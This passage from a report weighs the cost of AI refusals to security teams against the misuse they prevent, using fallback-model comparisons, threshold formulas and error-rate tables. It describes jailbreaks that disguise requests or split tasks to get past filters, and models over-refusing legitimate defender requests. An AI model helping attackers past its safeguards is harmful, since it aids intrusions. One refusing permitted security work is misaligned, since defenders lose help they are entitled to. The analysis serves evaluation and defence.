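The provider should report this separately for small organisations and individuals, who may find it harder to prove what they do. The three figures would all exclude defenders who never apply, so even an excellent programme could leave much of the total cost.

### Which fallback should a SOC use?

A fallback model does not prevent the refusal, but it gives the analyst another model to use. Cisco Talos describes several ways for a SOC to control its own second model, from buying hardware to sharing a model with other companies. The table compares these options with a provider's automatic switch to another model.

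| Fallback | Cost | Ability | Privacy | Readiness during an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Provider's weaker model** | Little or no setup | Usually lower, and it may refuse too | The same provider sees the case | Immediate, if the account still works |
| **Open-weight model on the SOC's machines** | Hardware and specialist staff | Depends on the model and hardware | The case stays inside | Good if already running, poor otherwise |
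| **Open-weight model on rented machines** | Rental fees, less maintenance | Can be as good as on the SOC's machines | The host handles the case | Depends on reserved capacity |
| **Shared model for a whole sector** | Divided among members | Could be high with enough funding | Members must agree who can see what | Uncertain when many members need it at once |

The provider's own fallback is the obvious choice for small teams. It often works well, and on the Splunk investigation Opus 4.8 even outscored Fable 5. But when the switch is quick, users may not notice a drop in quality. Claude Code users can turn off automatic switching so that the conversation pauses instead, which makes sense when an analyst would rather choose the next model than get a weaker answer.

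A second model from the same provider also shares some of the same risks, such as an account restriction that can affect both. Political decisions can remove access too. In June 2026 the US government restricted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking it to reverse the decision, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Kelley and DiMolfetta's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reported on 1 July that the Commerce Department had allowed both to return. A SOC that depended on either model needed a replacement for reasons unrelated to refusals.

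Running an open-weight model in-house avoids this dependence and keeps stolen passwords and customer data inside the company, but it is the most demanding option. Cisco Talos warns that buying the necessary processors can take months and that most security teams, unlike Hugging Face's, lack the staff to run them. Renting machines removes much of that work, but dedicated capacity is often scarce, and shared services may apply their own filters.

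Talos also suggests a hybrid, in which software sends ordinary requests to a hosted model and passes refused ones to a model the SOC controls. Talos says this gives "a guaranteed response", but the response can be wrong, and the analyst may spend longer checking it than doing the work by hand. The SOC also becomes responsible for preventing misuse, since the provider's filter no longer covers those requests. It should limit who can use the second model and log their requests.

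The shared model is still only a proposal. It could give hospitals or water companies a system that none could afford alone, but attacks often hit many organisations in a sector at once. If a shared system can handle four six-hour investigations at a time, that is plenty in a normal week. But if one campaign hits 12 members on the same morning, the last four will wait 12 hours before the model starts on their cases. Members would need to agree beforehand on who goes first.

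Talos has a commercial interest in this debate through its owner, Cisco, which sells security products and data centre equipment and so could profit if SOCs ran their own models. Cisco also benefits from hosted models. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* names Cisco as an example of a company that can build OpenAI's cyber capabilities into its products, and Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists it as a launch partner for Claude Mythos Preview. These ties don't make Talos's advice wrong, but the advice has a larger weakness. Talos gives no measurements for its claim that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, so a SOC should test that claim before buying anything.

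### What preparation changes

Return to the invented SOC that sends 200 legitimate malware-analysis requests a month and has 30 refused. Without a prepared fallback, each refusal adds 22 minutes on average. Suppose the SOC now keeps a second model running, connected to the same tools. It resolves 90% of the refused requests in two minutes each. Analysts do another 9% by hand, at 60 minutes each, and abandon 1% after 20 minutes:

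average added time = 0.90 × 2 + 0.09 × 60 + 0.01 × 20 = 7.4 minutes.

| | Without preparation | With preparation |
|---|---|---|
| **Refusal rate** | 15% | 15% |
| **Added minutes per refusal** | 22 | 7.4 |
| **Added minutes per month** | 660 | 222 |
| **Tasks abandoned per month** | 1.5 | 0.3 |

The preparation cuts the time the SOC loses by about two-thirds but leaves the refusal rate unchanged, so the refusal rate alone doesn't show the benefit.

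The saving is about 7.3 hours a month, which may not be enough to justify the second model. If maintaining it takes eight hours a month, the team loses slightly more time than it saves in ordinary work. The stronger reasons for having a fallback are that analysts abandon fewer tasks and that it matters most in an emergency. In the invented version of the Hugging Face investigation, three of the four added hours went on blocked requests and setting up the second model. A tested fallback that took over at the first refusal would remove nearly all of those three hours, but not the fourth, which was lost because the second model was slower.

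The reduction in cost depends on whether the fallback model can do the work, which a SOC should find out before an attack. The team can test this by running the refusal audit that Talos recommends on material from closed cases and sending the same material to the fallback. ESET has found an attacker trying to provoke refusals in AI code scanners, which is one reason to use real samples. The team should keep the samples isolated and check that the model's tools can read them without running them.

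In a small test of this kind from the SANS Internet Storm Center, Bruneau gave Gemma, a small model running locally, the hashes of malware collected by a honeypot, a decoy system that attracts attackers. A hash is a short fingerprint that identifies a file. Bruneau concluded that the model's summaries were useful as long as it came with the right sources for further checks, and relied on VirusTotal for an immediate risk rating. This supports testing a fallback with its tools attached, but it doesn't show that Gemma could explain the malware, because a hash contains none of the malicious code.

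The SANS Institute similarly notes that larger models can't take apart a malware sample without suitable software. A fallback model may be ready in two minutes, but if it can't search the SOC's logs, the analyst may still spend an hour copying records into it.

A realistic drill would start with an old incident and block the main model halfway through. The evaluator can then time how long the analyst takes to move the case to the fallback model and reach the next correct finding. At least one drill should take place on a night shift, since the person who knows how to start the fallback may not be there. SANS has also published a nine-question readiness check based on the Hugging Face incident, which a team can complete before it has a fallback to test.

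## How should the cost be weighed against the misuse that refusals prevent?

A prepared SOC can reduce the operational cost of refusals but can rarely eliminate it, so someone still has to decide whether preventing misuse justifies the remaining cost. That depends on how likely a request is to be malicious and how much harm answering it could do.

### A threshold for refusing

Suppose a filter can't tell whether a request comes from a defender or an attacker. Let p be the chance that it is malicious, H the harm from serving a malicious request, and D the cost of refusing a legitimate one. Serving the request does p × H of harm on average, and refusing it costs (1 − p) × D. Refusing is therefore the better choice when

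p > D ÷ (D + H).

Let D be $50, which is about 38 minutes of an analyst's time at $78 an hour. For H, Linder and colleagues suggest combining how much an answer raises an attacker's chance of success with how much harm the attack would do. If an answer raises that chance from 10% to 12%, and the attack would do $2.5 million of damage, H is 0.02 × $2.5 million, or $50,000. The threshold is 50 ÷ 50,050, or about 0.1%, so the filter should refuse even if it turns away nearly a thousand defenders for every attacker.

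The threshold moves almost in proportion to H.

| Harm from serving a malicious request (H) | Refuse if the chance of malice exceeds |
|---|---|
| **$500** | 9.1% |
| **$5,000** | 1% |
| **$50,000** | 0.1% |
| **$5 million** | 0.001% |

H is hard to estimate because it is an average, and rare disasters can make up most of it. Linder and colleagues note that a small fraction of attacks cause a disproportionate share of the harm. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 malicious requests cause $1,000 of damage each, and the other one causes $49 million. The average is about $50,000, with 98% of it from that one request. If the disaster follows one request in 10,000 instead, H falls to about $5,900 and the threshold rises to 0.8%. If it follows one in 100, the threshold falls to 0.01%. Nobody has a record of thousands of malicious requests and their consequences, so two careful people could easily choose thresholds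 that differ by a factor of 80.

Anthropic reasoned this way about biology. It expected Fable 5's filters to block many legitimate biology users at first, and accepted this because misuse "could potentially be catastrophic".

The cost of a refusal can also include the risk of a rare disaster. In the invented SOC, a refused malware request wastes 22 minutes of an analyst's time, worth about $29, and carries a 1-in-600 chance of an extra missed attack. If a missed attack costs $20,000, D is about $62. If it costs $10.22 million, D is about $17,000, and the threshold for an H of $50,000 rises from 0.12% to 25%. An evaluator who includes catastrophes in H but only analysts' time in D will find almost any refusal justified.

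### When most blocks are mistakes

Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is malicious, and a filter blocks 99% of malicious requests and 2% of legitimate ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it blocks 99 of the 100 malicious ones and 1,998 of the 99,900 legitimate ones. Only 99 of its 2,097 blocks, or about 5%, are correct. Most blocks are wrong because malicious requests are rare, and most detection alerts are false alarms for the same reason.

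Although 95% of the people this filter stops have done nothing wrong, it prevents $4.95 million of harm at a cost of about $100,000 if D is $50 and H is $50,000. With the same D, it would be worth having as long as H was more than about $1,000. To judge whether a filter is too strict, we need to know D and H as well as the share of its blocks that are correct.

Part of a filter can also do more harm than good even when the overall result is good. Suppose these blocks come from a filter that uses the danger scores described earlier, with a safety margin from 0.5 to 0.8.

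| Danger score | Legitimate requests blocked | Malicious requests blocked | Share malicious | Cost of blocks | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Above 0.8** | 498 | 98 | 16% | $24,900 | $4.9 million |
| **0.5 to 0.8** | 1,500 | 1 | 0.07% | $75,000 | $50,000 |

The filter as a whole prevents about 50 times as much harm as it causes, but its safety margin does more harm than good. On these numbers, the provider should raise the cut-off to 0.8. If H were $100,000, it should keep the current cut-off. Evaluators therefore need results for requests near the cut-off, because those are the ones a policy change would affect.

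### The case for a wide safety margin

Anthropic writes that Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, finds and exploits flaws better than any other model and "all but the most skilled human security experts". Anthropic's main defence of its wide margin is that it allowed a general release, so that people could have the model's other abilities.

If the alternative was no public release, most of the cost of over-refusal disappears. An analyst whose request falls back to Opus 4.8 loses some time in the switch but gets the model they would have used anyway, and everyone else gets a better one. This is a strong argument for releasing Fable 5 with heavy filters, but a weaker one for leaving those filters unchanged, because after the release the choice is between stricter and looser filters. Anthropic seems to agree. According to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to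 public*, it described the guardrails at launch as "still stricter than would be ideal", and it has since reduced its cybersecurity blocks.

A wide margin also helps against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Suppose disguising an exploit request lowers its danger score from 0.9 to 0.7. A filter with a cut-off of 0.5 still blocks it, but one with a cut-off of 0.8 lets it through. The one malicious request in the safety margin above could therefore become many once the provider raised the cut-off and attackers adjusted. To find out whether a margin is too wide, an evaluator has to test a narrower one against people who are trying to get past it.

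Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks told SC Media that the safeguards are "speed bumps rather than barricades", which slow attackers but probably won't stop the most determined. That lowers the value of each correct block. If blocking a malicious request prevents only a tenth of the harm, H should be $5,000 instead of $50,000, and the threshold rises to 1%. The filter with 2,097 blocks would still be worth having, though its safety margin would be even harder to justify.

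### Would attackers use another model anyway?

Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* argues that refusals don't hinder attackers at all, because they can choose an open-weight model that rarely refuses or remove the safety training from one that does. Campbell and colleagues add that the imbalance will grow as both sides use agents. An attacker can pick any model for an agent, while a defender usually has to use one the organisation has approved. If they are right, refusals mostly hurt defenders and prevent very little misuse.

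Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports on Talos research that found hackers used mostly closed models and often got past their refusals. The logs came from people careless enough to expose them, so more skilled attackers may behave differently. But the finding suggests that many attackers don't switch to an open-weight model even when they could, so a provider that refused them more reliably might prevent some harm.

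H should include only the harm an attacker couldn't have done with another available model, and this part of the argument is sound. Anthropic applies the same principle when it rates jailbreaks, and gives the example of one that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. That jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw. Every scanner now detects it, so the same jailbreak gives an attacker nothing new and gets the lowest rating.

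By this standard, the classifier that Anthropic trained to block the Amazon researchers' method is hard to justify when each request is judged separately. Weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration the researchers had obtained. Blocking such requests therefore prevents almost no extra harm. However, the US government had restricted Fable 5 after learning of the researchers' method, and Anthropic developed the classifier while working with the government. If the classifier helped to end the restriction, it benefited every Fable 5 user, and the threshold formula doesn't include that benefit.

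The best closed models have had a large lead over open-weight models in harder attacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American government institutes that test AI models, compared the open-weight Kimi K3 with leading US models whose filters the institutes had turned off.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Strongest US models |
|---|---|---|
| **Running the attacker's own code through flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine** | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
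| **Progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network** | Step 17 on average | Step 28.5 on average |
| **Completing the whole attack** | 1 of 10 attempts | 6 and 7 of 10 attempts |

Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. The simulated network had no defenders, so the results probably overstate what either group could do to a well-run company. They still show that in July 2026 an attacker refused by a leading US model could become much less capable by switching to Kimi K3, at least on hard exploits.

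Closed models' lead over open-weight models doesn't last long. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the open-weight GLM-5.2 was about four months behind closed models on short tasks and nearly seven months behind on long attacks. The gap was six to ten months for most of 2025. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found Kimi K3 much more reliable in long sessions than the earlier open-weight models it had tested, though its search for new flaws didn't produce a confirmed security impact. An estimate of H can therefore go out of date within months. UK AISI regards the lag as time for defenders to prepare using the strongest closed models, but they can't make full use of it if those models refuse to help.

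Two further quantities turn total harm into the H that belongs in the threshold formula:

H = total harm × (1 − share of refused attackers who switch × relative success of the other model).

The table uses invented values and a D of $50.

| Malicious request | Total harm | Attackers who switch | Relative success of the other model | H | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exploit that only the best closed models can write** | $50,000 | 50% | 0% | $50,000 | 0.1% |
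| **Easier exploit** | $50,000 | 50% | 80% | $30,000 | 0.17% |
| **Easier exploit, and every attacker switches** | $50,000 | 100% | 80% | $10,000 | 0.5% |
| **Explanation of known malware** | $200 | 50% | 100% | $100 | 33% |

In this example, attackers' alternatives make a fairly small difference to whether a provider should refuse exploit requests. Even if every attacker switches to an alternative, the provider should refuse once 1 request in 200 is malicious. Talos and Campbell et al. have a much stronger case on malware analysis, where an answer does little damage and other models can give it just as well.

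Defenders can switch models too. If open-weight models have nearly caught up, as Talos believes, a SOC with one ready to use loses little when a hosted model refuses. In the earlier example, a prepared fallback cut the average loss from about $29 to $10. Refusals mainly hurt defenders who have no second model or whose employers won't let them use one.

### Removing attack knowledge in training

A developer can also make a model worse at attacks instead of training it to refuse them. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). In Moonshot's own exploit test, a version trained without this change solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and Kimi K3 solved 33.3%.

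Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot noticed the model getting better at exploiting flaws as training continued. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the later reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and reward. It removed both and kept the general programming tasks. To test the result, it gave the model recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the software's protections turned on, and three attempts to run its own code on the target.

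The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but it still solved four tasks out of five. They may also have kept less from attackers than the 9.5-point drop suggests, because attackers could already use DeepSeek's rival open model V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on the same test. An uncut Kimi would have scored 4.8 points higher than that, which is a rough measure of the new ability that Moonshot withheld. The other 4.7 points of the drop put Kimi below V4.1-Flash. The comparison is approximate because the two models may solve different tasks.

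Moonshot's account gives no figure for how much the cuts hurt defenders. Models learn how attacks work from security material, so removing it could easily make a model worse at explaining them. Suppose its accuracy on malware analysis also fell from 90.5% to 81%. A SOC with 200 such requests a month would get 19 more wrong answers. If each wasted an hour, the SOC would lose 19 hours a month, more than the 14.2 hours that the invented SOC lost to all its refusals. None of this would appear in a refusal log. Verified access couldn't restore the missing knowledge, because a vetted analyst would get the same model as everyone else.

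The loss may also be much smaller than that. Reading malware depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot tried to preserve. Measuring the loss would require running both versions on defensive tasks such as decoding scripts and reconstructing an intrusion from logs. Only Moonshot can do this for Kimi K3.1 Pro, unless it shares the uncut version.

Removing data makes more sense for open-weight models than for hosted ones. Once people can download a model, its developer can't force them to use a filter, monitor what they do or ban them, and UK AISI notes that they can often undo refusal training easily. A hosted provider can keep the knowledge in the model and control who uses it. Moonshot argues that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. Those teams would benefit from a model that is good at finding flaws, so removing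 data probably takes away some of that benefit.

### Can a block reveal a flaw?

CrowdStrike's *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities* proposes that guardrails "can signify issues that defenders can interpret and act on". For example, if a filter stops a model halfway through a routine review of a company's code, the model may have found something an attacker could exploit.

Suppose 5% of a company's files contain a serious flaw, and a filter interrupts the review of 60% of those files and 10% of the others. About 24% of the files whose reviews were interrupted would then contain a serious flaw, so a team with limited time should check them first. This would recover some of the value of the lost answers. Interruptions would help much less in incident response, because an analyst who asks about an attacker's script already knows that it is suspicious.

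### Reporting both errors side by side

Campbell and colleagues want evaluations to measure both refusals of defenders and harmful compliance, meaning help given to attackers. A single score for both can be misleading. The score Saebo and colleagues used for CyberDualEval gives equal weight to a one-point rise in refusals of safe requests and a one-point rise in answers to risky ones. If 1 request in 1,000 is malicious, equal weighting is right only when the harm from answering a malicious request (H) is 999 times the harm from refusing a legitimate one (D).

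A single figure that combines different tasks can also mislead. Anthropic reported that about 5% of all sessions had any fallback, which a practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US mistook for Fable 5's false positive rate. The practitioner's team saw "significantly more" blocks on legitimate security requests. Ordinary terms such as "CVE", the label for a publicly known flaw, often triggered these blocks.

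The two error rates are better reported side by side for each task and access tier. The table uses invented values to show how a reader could then apply the threshold reasoning. Each row covers 100,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious for ordinary accounts and one is malicious for verified accounts. D is $50, and H is $500 for malware analysis and $50,000 for exploits.

| Task and access | Legitimate requests refused | Malicious requests served | Cost of refusals | Harm from served requests | Harm if the model refused nothing |
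|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Malware analysis, ordinary** | 15% | 20% | $749,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| **Malware analysis, verified** | 3% | 70% | $150,000 | $350 | $500 |
| **Exploit development, ordinary** | 90% | 1% | $4.5 million | $50,000 | $5 million |
| **Exploit development, verified** | 10% | 60% | $500,000 | $30,000 | $50,000 |

In the table, refusals cost less than the misuse they prevent only for exploit development on ordinary accounts, where the total loss is $4.55 million with refusals and $5 million without them. If H for exploits were $5 million, refusing would also reduce losses on verified accounts. Providers and evaluators should therefore publish the two error rates and the number of requests behind each, and report any estimates of D and H separately so that readers can substitute their own.

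A SOC can measure how often a model refuses its legitimate requests, but it can't safely infer from its own traffic how often the model helps attackers. The provider or an outside tester has to measure that with deliberately malicious requests, including disguised ones and tasks split into innocent-looking pieces. Both measurements should use the same model version and safeguards.

The set of malicious test requests also has to be large. If a model serves none of 100 malicious requests, the true rate at which it serves them could still be as high as about 3%. On ordinary accounts in the example, that rate would mean three served exploit requests and $150,000 of harm, three times the figure in the table. Testers would need about 1,000 malicious requests without a failure to lower the upper limit to 0.3%.
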